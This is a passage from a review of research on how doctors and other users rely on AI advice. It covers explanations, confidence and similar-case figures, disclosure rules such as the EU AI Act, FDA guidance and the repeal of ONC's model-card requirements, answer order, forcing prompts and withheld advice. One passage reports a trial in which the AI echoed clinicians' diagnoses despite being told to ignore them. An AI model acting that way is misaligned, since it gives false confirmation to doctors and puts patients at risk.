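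They tested this by asking people recruited online to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

In a study of 340 participants, the line made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that a small maze takes little effort to solve, so the line saves hardly any work. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, tracing a line is far easier than finding a route.

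Another group read the same route in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. The words gave the same information as the line but were harder to check.

The researchers then made the error obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. In a small exploratory test, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. In a separate experiment with 114 people, participants followed wrong suggestions less often when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer, so the reward for being right mattered as well as the effort of checking.

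When lay people judged moles, LLM rationales made an answer easier to accept without making it much easier to check, which may help explain why the rationales misled them.

Medical sources are also harder to check than mazes. A guideline passage seldom proves anything as directly as a line through a wall proves that the AI is wrong. Designers also can't easily copy the blue line, because software that could detect where a medical answer went wrong could correct it.

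Some citation errors are easy to detect. If an LLM has to quote its source word for word, ordinary software can search the source for the quotation and reject the answer if the words aren't there. *Show Your Work* studies this kind of requirement for LLMs that classify the eligibility criteria of clinical trials. The check catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the answer.

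### What the doctor needs to see

A linked source saves the most time when it shows the exact passage. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a doctor would spend 30 minutes to avoid acting on an error. A check that always finds the error is worth up to 3 minutes of her time. She should read a highlighted passage if it takes 20 seconds, but not search an 80-page guideline for 10 minutes. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* describes a manual fact-checking method that its designers thought clinicians were unlikely to use routinely.

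A passage can be too short, though. A guideline might recommend doxycycline for rosacea in one paragraph and exclude pregnant women in the next. If the display shows only the first paragraph, a doctor treating a pregnant patient will see clear support for the wrong drug. The display should therefore let the doctor read the surrounding text without searching for it.

She also needs to know where the passage comes from and how old it is. Chanda and colleagues withheld the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the reputation of its source. That was sensible for an experiment, but a doctor at work who can't see the source can't tell whether newer guidance has replaced it. Similarly, a link to the original judgment in *Katta Sujatha Reddy* would have been genuine, but nothing in its text would have shown that the court had since recalled it.

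Evidence against the answer may be the hardest kind to provide, because the systems described here show the evidence for it. CORA's LLM received ten passages, but the physicians saw only those it listed, at most five. If one of the others contradicted the answer, the physicians had no way of knowing. A system could show the strongest passage against the AI's answer or, when the doctor's first answer differs from the AI's, search for evidence supporting the doctor's.

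Showing opposing evidence adds reading time and may make doctors reject correct advice, which was already the more common mistake in the CORA study. It would probably be most useful when the AI and the doctor disagree and the consequences are serious. Chanda and colleagues suggest other designs, such as warning doctors when the search found only weak evidence, stating whether a passage proves the answer or merely covers the same topic, and requiring an explicit check before doctors change their answers. They haven't tested any of these ideas, and the first two would need software that judges evidence better than the physicians in their study did.

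## What users are told about the system as a whole

A linked guideline helps a doctor check one claim, but it doesn't show how often the software is right, which patients its developers tested it on, or where it tends to fail. Developers usually put this information in a manual or a model card, a short standard document that describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses. A facts label is a one-page version for clinicians, laid out like a nutrition label.

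Hospitals need system-level information to decide whether to buy a tool and where to use it. Occasionally, a clinician can also use it to decide whether to rely on the tool for a particular patient. If the developers of a sepsis model tested it only on adults, a doctor treating a nine-year-old has good reason to disregard its score. But that fact doesn't help the doctor decide whether an alert for an adult patient is false.

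Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide when a condition is rare. In the 2026 test of Epic's updated sepsis model by Wong, Currey and colleagues, 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been correct for 96.7% of stays. The share of alarms that are correct is more informative, but it is still an average over all patients who trigger an alarm.

### Five ways to describe an AI's performance

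*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such information improves decisions. The 272 participants were US adults recruited online, not professionals. Each saw a table of facts about a person in California, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They made 10 practice guesses, then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after every guess whether it was right.

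One group worked alone. The other four saw an AI's prediction from the start, in one of these forms:

- the prediction only;
- the prediction, after an introduction explaining that the AI was right 80% of the time;
- the prediction with a confidence score;
- the prediction with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people.

To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups using a series of questions about their characteristics. For each new person, the display showed how often the AI had been right about others in the same group, for example 82.5%.

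The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40 people. The researchers chose these cases so that in about half of them the confidence score and the similar-case figure were both below 80%, which was a useful warning. In the rest, both were above 80% and therefore misleading.

The table shows average scores and the odds that participants gave the same answer as the AI, relative to the odds for participants who saw only its prediction. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

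| What participants saw | Average score | Odds ratio, AI right | Odds ratio, AI wrong with a warning | Odds ratio, AI wrong with a misleadingly high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy added | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence score added | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Similar-case accuracy added | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

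Only the groups shown confidence scores or the AI's accuracy on similar cases scored significantly higher than people who worked alone. Participants shown the AI's overall accuracy along with its prediction scored 0.6 percentage points higher than those shown the prediction alone, a difference of about a quarter of one guess in 40. This is unsurprising, because a participant who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time still can't tell which 8 predictions to reject. The group shown overall accuracy scored slightly below the 80% they would have earned by copying the AI every time.

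Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) apply these results to medicine in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. They write that telling users the AI's overall accuracy, the figure most often given in practice, didn't improve decisions, but telling them how it performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

The last of these claims needs a qualification. When the AI was wrong and the figures were misleadingly high, people who saw the similar-case figure had nearly twice the odds of following the AI as people who saw only the prediction. They did better only than the group that saw confidence scores, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

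Neither figure clearly reduced over-reliance overall. Participants followed fewer of the errors that came with a warning but more of those that came with a high figure, and the change across all eight errors wasn't significant. The higher scores came mostly from participants accepting correct advice, the odds of which roughly doubled.

The advantage over a plain accuracy figure is also uncertain. The similar-case group scored 1.9 points higher than the group told only the overall accuracy, but judging by the spread of scores, chance would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. Both significant results are comparisons with the people who worked alone, whom the researchers recruited separately rather than randomly assigning them with the others.

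### What counts as a similar case

For the income experiment, Behzad and colleagues chose people for whom the confidence score and the similar-case figure were either both above 80% or both below it. That made the two displays comparable, but it excluded cases where the figures fell on opposite sides of 80%, which is where a record of past performance would add most. Suppose an AI is 95% confident that a patient has pneumonia, but has been right about only 60% of patients with her combination of age, lung disease and earlier surgery. A clinician who saw only the confidence score would miss the warning in that record.

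A similar-case figure also depends on how the developers define "similar". If they group patients by age alone, each group is large and the AI's accuracy in it is close to its overall average. If they add sex, three diagnoses and the type of scanner, the group resembles the patient much more closely but may contain only 12 people. If the AI was correct for 6 of them, its observed accuracy is 50%, and its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

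Developers can steady a small group's figure by blending it with the overall one. If they give an overall accuracy of 80% the weight of 20 patients, the blended figure is

(6 + 0.8 × 20) / (12 + 20) = 22 / 32 = 69%.

This is less likely to be very wrong than 50%, but it moves estimates for patients from unusual groups towards the average, which is most likely to mislead for those patients. A display should therefore give the number of past cases as well as the percentage.

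The past cases must also be ones the model didn't learn from. The income model was right about 90% of the people in its training data but only 80% of new people. A hospital that calculated similar-case accuracy from training data would overstate the model's accuracy for every group. It would instead need local patients with confirmed diagnoses, which again means waiting for the right answer.

### Telling radiologists how they and the AI performed

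Doctors might use an AI better if they were given feedback on how its record compared with their own. Agarwal and colleagues cite analyses in which radiologists with accurate beliefs about their own accuracy benefited more from AI. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such feedback with eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy, who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans.

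In the first stage, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases alone, saw the AI's prediction for each and then made a final decision. At least 30 days later, she received a page of results that listed her accuracy before and after seeing the AI's predictions, the AI's accuracy, and the number of diagnoses she had changed for better or worse. She had to answer a question about the figures before continuing. She then judged 100 cases, 50 of them repeated from the first stage, with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

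On the 50 repeated cases, the radiologists were right 62.5% of the time alone, 65.7% with the AI in the first stage, and 64.7% in the second stage. The AI by itself scored 70.0%. The one-point fall between the stages amounts to half a case per radiologist and wasn't significant, but the study had too few radiologists and cases to rule out a benefit of a few points.

The first stage shows why there was room for improvement. The published counts include 181 decisions in which a radiologist and the AI at first disagreed, and they yield the two reliance ratios:

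- RAIR: the AI was right in 109 of these decisions, and the radiologists switched to its answer in 29, or 27%.
- RSR: the radiologists were right in the other 72, and they kept their answer in 64, or 89%.

The radiologists were therefore very good at resisting wrong advice but poor at accepting right advice. For the dermatology physicians who used CORA, both ratios were close to 64%. Feedback that the AI was more accurate should have encouraged the radiologists to switch more often.

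They did agree with the AI slightly more afterwards, in 78.4% of the second stage's cases compared with 75.5% of the first's. But the two stages used partly different cases, and the AI was more accurate on the second set (76.0% compared with 69.3%), so some of the extra agreement may only mean that both were right more often. The radiologists also no longer had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Because feedback and the order of work changed together, the effect of either one is unknown. (The next section covers experiments on the order of work.)

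The feedback may have achieved so little partly because of its content. A radiologist who learns that she gets 63% right and the AI 69% has an argument for always following the AI, which few doctors would accept as a way to practise. She needs to know which cases the AI handles better, and the totals didn't show that. Chen and colleagues' participants reported that the AI marked too many harmless areas and missed some tumours. They asked for a probability of cancer for each case and for better results in one part of the prostate, the transition zone.

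Feedback showing the AI's better record also did not seem to raise the radiologists' trust in it. They rated their trust at 3 out of 5 on average after the first stage and 2.5 after the second, though eight people are too few to establish a decline.

### Can users learn the weak spots for themselves?

In the income experiment, participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better. Gurney and colleagues think this suggests that people calibrate their trust through exposure to a system and not through explanation. This is possible, but every group learned the right answer after every guess. Without a group that received no feedback, the experiment can't show how much the exposure contributed.

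*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives reason for doubt. It reports two experiments on people recruited online who said they worked as doctors, with data analysed from 105 participants in one and 118 in the other. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

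The AI's labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The doctors then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Experiment and label | Patients treated | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
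|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors treated far more of the patients whom the AI had labelled as sensitive, and at the end they still believed that the drug worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, their rating of the drug for the "low sensitivity" group was almost exactly right, so the label seems to have misled them mainly by making them overestimate how well the drug worked for the group labelled as sensitive.

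Participants' own treatment decisions made the labels look accurate. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A doctor who noticed that difference could reasonably think the AI was right, but the difference arose only because she had treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients. To discover the error, she had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients under each label, which were both 70%.

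That kind of loop could harm patients. The doctors withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients and 3 of the other 30. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the label led to about five fewer recoveries in the first group than in the second.

The second experiment had no such loop, because the same share of both groups recovered whatever the doctors did. The average doctor treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, and around 70% of each recovered. The doctors therefore had evidence on the screen that the drug was useless, but they still rated its effectiveness at 47. People commonly credit a treatment when most patients who take it get better, even if most would have got better anyway.

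Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible at first. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and clinical training encourages them to follow established classifications. The experiments also left out the medical history a doctor would normally have. But deferring to an unfamiliar system doesn't explain why the doctors also misjudged the drug after 60 patients.

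The doctors didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI, and Vinas and colleagues suspect the doctors assumed someone had. The researchers think the doctors might have taken the outcomes more seriously if the software had been labelled experimental. If so, such a label would be useful, but they didn't test one. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

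Participants who guessed incomes always saw the right answer, whatever they guessed, but a doctor who withholds a drug doesn't find out how that patient would have responded to it. Her experience can therefore make an AI's mistake look correct.

Training cases with known answers avoid this problem. *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of doctors who received advice labelled as coming from an AI, suggests introducing a new system with selected cases that show its strengths and weaknesses. A radiologist might work through 20 scans, including kinds the AI often gets wrong, and see the correct diagnosis after each. She would learn where to be careful before using the system with patients. It is still unclear what form of this training works best.

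### What disclosure rules cover

Regulators mostly rely on documents instead of training cases. These experiments suggest judging any disclosure rule by whether users get the information when they are making a decision and whether it concerns the case they are deciding.

| Rule | Main content | Reaches the user at the moment of decision? | Concerns the case at hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known risks | Not necessarily | At most, the patient's group |
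| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design that allows effective human oversight | Possibly, through the interface | No reliability figure required |
| FDA guidance on decision support | The basis for a recommendation, so that a clinician can review it | Yes, if developers follow it | Partly |
| US health-IT rule on source attributes | Model-card information about predictive tools | Only if she looks it up | No |

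None of these rules requires the software to state how likely its advice is to be right for the current patient.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets disclosure duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices, and tools that help judges research the law or apply it to facts. A law firm's research chatbot generally isn't classed as high-risk, so these duties won't apply to most of what lawyers use.

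Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect its performance or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and the system's performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and repeats the requirement that the instructions state their accuracy.

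Those instructions go to the "deployer", the organisation or person that uses the system professionally. In a hospital, they may be stored as a PDF on the purchasing department's server. The accuracy figure in them is the kind that made no clear difference in the income experiment. The figures for particular groups are closer to the similar-case figure, but a doctor who has read them must still remember months later that, for example, the system does worse on patients over 80.

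Article 14 deals more directly with the moment of decision. It requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. A developer could meet part of this duty with a good display, for instance one that warns when a patient falls outside the tested population. But the article does not specify how to meet the duty, and awareness of automation bias may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had been trained in AI.

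Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after its release is distorted by its own earlier output. The loop in the drug experiment was different because the software never changed. The doctors learned the wrong lesson, and correcting the model's training data wouldn't have prevented that.

The EU has postponed all of these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as tools for judges, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. The delay gives researchers time to test which kinds of instructions doctors and judges actually use.

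### The FDA's approach

In the United States, disclosure depends partly on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from this regulation. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and doesn't have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption.

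The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains what such a review involves. It recommends describing in plain language the intended patients, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends that the output point out relevant gaps in the patient's information, such as missing or unexpected values. This recommendation passes both tests better than anything in the other rules. For example, a doctor who sees "no kidney test on record" beside a recommended dose learns what is missing for this patient when she needs to know it.

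The exemption is based on the assumption, though, that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The CORA experiment is a reason for caution, because most raters saw support in the cited passages for nearly half of its wrong answers.

The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles in 2024 for software that does count as a medical device. The principles encourage developers to consider who needs information and when, and to deliver it through the software's interface. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 adds recommendations on labelling and a sample model card. Neither document is binding, so what a radiologist sees beside a scan still depends largely on the developer.

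### The US model-card rule and its repeal

The most detailed US disclosure rule applied to electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies record software, and hospitals have financial reasons to use certified products. ONC's HTI-1 rule took effect on 11 March 2024, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule*, and required developers who supply predictive tools with certified software to disclose a list of facts called source attributes.

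Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes these as the agency's "AI model card" requirements. They covered the tool's intended use, target patients and users, known risks, training data and external validation process. Healthcare Finance News's *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that the aim was to give clinical users a consistent baseline of information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. The rule had a wide reach because certified software supports care in more than 96% of US hospitals. A typical tool it covered is a sepsis score supplied with a hospital's record system.

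In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, and many commenters objected.

ONC withdrew much of the plan, and its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes only 14 criteria. But the rule still abolishes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

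The agency's first reason has some support if "clinical utility" means better decisions about individual patients. A model card is the same for every patient, and a nurse responding to an alert at 3 a.m. is unlikely to open one. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made little difference in the income experiment, and Chen and colleagues detected no difference when they showed radiologists a page of performance statistics. Neither study tested model cards, so the evidence that they don't help at the bedside is indirect.

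Hospitals also use the information earlier, when they choose a tool and decide who should respond to its alerts. Only 12% of alerts were correct in the independent test of an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model. A hospital that knew this in advance could plan for seven false alarms for every real one, choose a different threshold or decline to switch the model on. None of the experiments here examined such decisions. Even if a rule doesn't help the nurse, it can still prevent a hospital from buying a tool that nobody has validated on patients like its own.

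Developers still have duties after the repeal. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises makers of predictive tools to check their obligations under customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and any applicable FDA requirements. Contracts may now matter most, because a hospital can ask for more than the old rule required. It could insist on results for its own patients, broken down by ward and age group, and on a line beside each alert such as "Of the last 100 alerts on this ward, 18 were correct". A large hospital could negotiate such terms more easily than a rural clinic, which has fewer patients to test a model on and less to offer a supplier.

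## When the AI speaks, and what the user must do first

A message such as "18 of the last 100 alerts were correct" can help a nurse decide whether to call the doctor, but only if she reads it before she calls. People who see an AI's answer before forming their own opinion tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. But if they write down their own answer first, they may be reluctant to give it up.

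Designers can therefore change how people use advice without changing the advice. They can ask for the user's opinion first, interrupt her before she accepts an answer, remind her who is responsible, or hide advice that is likely to be wrong.

### Before or after the first opinion

In radiology, an AI is a "concurrent reader" if its results are on the screen while the radiologist reads the scan, and a "second reader" if they appear only afterwards. A European guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, reports that in several studies radiologists worked faster with a concurrent reader but performed slightly worse. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's diagnosis of a skin condition first led to worse results when the AI was wrong.

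People anchor on human opinions too. Two people read each mammogram in the UK's breast screening service. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that they agreed more often when the more experienced reader went first. Radiologists may defer less to an AI than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

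Committing to an answer makes people less likely to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 decisions, made by 27 people in an experiment outside medicine, where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. The analysis adjusted for whether the person's first answer was right, so the effect wasn't just due to confident people having better answers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice more when it is further from their first judgement, although it also cites a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong disagreement.

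Whether a user should judge a case before seeing the AI's answer depends on which of them is more accurate. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 75 cases out of 100 and an AI in 90. Both are right in 70, only the AI in 20, only the doctor in 5, and neither in 5. If seeing the AI's answer first leads her to follow it in 80% of disagreements, she will be right in 70 + 16 + 1 = 87 cases. If judging first leads her to follow it in only half of them, she will be right in about 82. If instead she were right in 90 cases alone and the AI in 75, she would be right in 78 after seeing the AI's answer first, and still in about 82 after judging first.

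### AI as a first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, using conventional resources such as medical websites, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. They could revise their answers after reading its analysis. In both groups, the AI could also compare its diagnoses with the physician's in a table and criticise each one.

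The physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. The three-point difference wasn't significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI alone averaged 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

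On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The invented example gives a similar result when the AI is more accurate than the doctor. When physicians saw the AI's analysis second, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But the researchers didn't plant errors in the analysis, so the trial provides little evidence about which order protects patients from bad advice.

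Goh and colleagues had used the same cases and found almost no benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their workflow for the improvement, which is plausible, since pasting in the whole case removed the need to write good questions. But their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The physicians who answered first also had a second attempt at each case, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

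The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had received them first and 3% if it hadn't. The researchers had told the model to ignore the clinician's answers, but it didn't always do so. A doctor who sees her own diagnoses on the AI's list may take this as confirmation when the AI has only repeated them. Software could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing her the result afterwards.

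Judging first also takes longer. Physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when they judged first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. After six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded, the gap was a statistically significant 92 seconds, or about half an hour over 20 patients. Those who judged first didn't seem to mind, as 98% said they enjoyed working with the tool, though they had volunteered for a study of AI.

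### Questions that force a second look

A cognitive forcing function is a step meant to stop users from accepting an AI's answer quickly, such as a delay before the answer appears or a question about why it might be wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the steps in that experiment also made people rely less on correct advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence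 that forcing can worsen automation bias, and warns of alert fatigue, in which physicians see so many prompts that they stop paying attention.

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested a very simple prompt in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. Twenty physicians in Japan each read 20 medical histories. Every history came with a list of ten possible diagnoses that an AI had drawn up from the patient's answers on a tablet. The physicians had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses. Half of them also had to say whether they thought the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis.

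The question didn't help. Physicians who had to answer it found the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that wasn't significant. They answered correctly for 87 of the 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis but for only 36 of the 100 that didn't, so they said yes to about three-quarters of the lists when only half contained it. They typically estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 72.5%, against 45% in the other group. So the question may have increased their trust, though with ten people in each group this could be chance.

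Physicians who judged a list correctly diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for those who misjudged it. Knowing the diagnosis improves both results, because a physician who recognises appendicitis can easily see whether it is on the list. One who doesn't recognise it has little to judge the list by, and the prompt gave her no new evidence. The difference therefore doesn't show that better trust calibration would have led to better diagnoses.

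### A warning light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave physicians some of that missing evidence in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. In this follow-up to their earlier trial, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each case.

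The trial's registry entry explains how the light works:

1. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings.
2. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests.
3. It is orange if the average is higher than that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 85% and 60% would average 80% and turn the light red.

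Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. Unlike the question about the AI's list, the display gave physicians a reason to doubt particular answers as they read them.

The trial can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the accuracy figure, although the income experiment suggests that an overall figure adds little. The light may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers added the errors to ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three LLMs were checking mistakes none of them had made. In ordinary use the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and other LLMs may share them, as Ding's exploratory check suggested. The light would then be green or orange for some wrong answers, and physicians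 who had learned to trust it might check those answers less.

### Reminding doctors who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether the way doctors and an AI's developers share responsibility affects diagnostic quality. Ninety-six physicians diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. They always gave their own diagnosis before seeing advice and a rationale from GPT-5.2, and they could revise their diagnosis if GPT-5.2's differed.

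The researchers told one group that the physician was fully responsible and another that responsibility was shared equally. A third, "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility only when they disagreed with the AI. The control group received none of these instructions.

| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
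| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

The dynamic group got about 1.25 more of the ten cases right than the control group, a significant difference. Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Equal responsibility may have reduced accuracy (P = 0.07), and it clearly made physicians' confidence match their accuracy less well.

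The dynamic and equal groups both changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, and did not differ significantly from each other. Since all four groups started with similar accuracy, the dynamic group must have made better changes. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who shared responsibility equally left some of the thinking to the AI, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

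The gap of 0.040 is less impressive than it looks, because it probably measures the difference between each physician's average confidence and overall accuracy. Like ECE, such a measure doesn't show whether physicians knew which of their answers were wrong. The gap is very unlikely to be an average over single answers, because physicians in the dynamic group were wrong 28% of the time. Even if they were certain of every right answer, their confidence in the wrong ones would have to average 14% or less to produce a gap of 0.040.

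Each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them faced real liability. Still, a reminder that appears only during disagreements adds little burden. The dynamic group even reported less mental effort than the control group, although Liu and Wu warn that doctors might start to ignore the reminders over time.

### When the AI withholds its advice

If an AI is likely to be wrong, the software can hide its answer and leave the case to the human. Researchers call this selective prediction, deferral or abstention. They have often estimated its benefit by assuming that people who get no advice decide exactly as they would without an AI.

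Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, the chronic lung disease COPD, or any combination of these. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with an AI that gave a separate score for each condition. One group saw every score. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few right ones. The table covers the conditions for which the AI's score was wrong or withheld.

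| Measure | Clinician alone | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the incorrect scores removed almost all the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than when they worked alone. Missing a needed treatment could be the more dangerous mistake, because delaying antibiotics can harm a patient with pneumonia more than an unnecessary dose would harm a patient without it.

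When the AI showed no score for a condition, clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, much as the mammography readers seem to have done when marks were missing. They had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but this evidently wasn't enough. The scores still on the screen may also have made those conditions come to mind more easily. Clinicians could also have been more tired by the time they used the AI, because the cases without it always came first.

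Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, but only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a score.

Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. Real software has to estimate uncertainty, so it will hide more good advice. In the medical exam test, GPT-4o's answers below the best cut-off were right 66% of the time. Hiding them all would remove about two right answers for every wrong one, whereas a warning would leave the right ones available.

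*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether withholding some advice makes people more willing to accept the rest. In the study, 455 people recruited online each made eight personal finance decisions. For about half the participants, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

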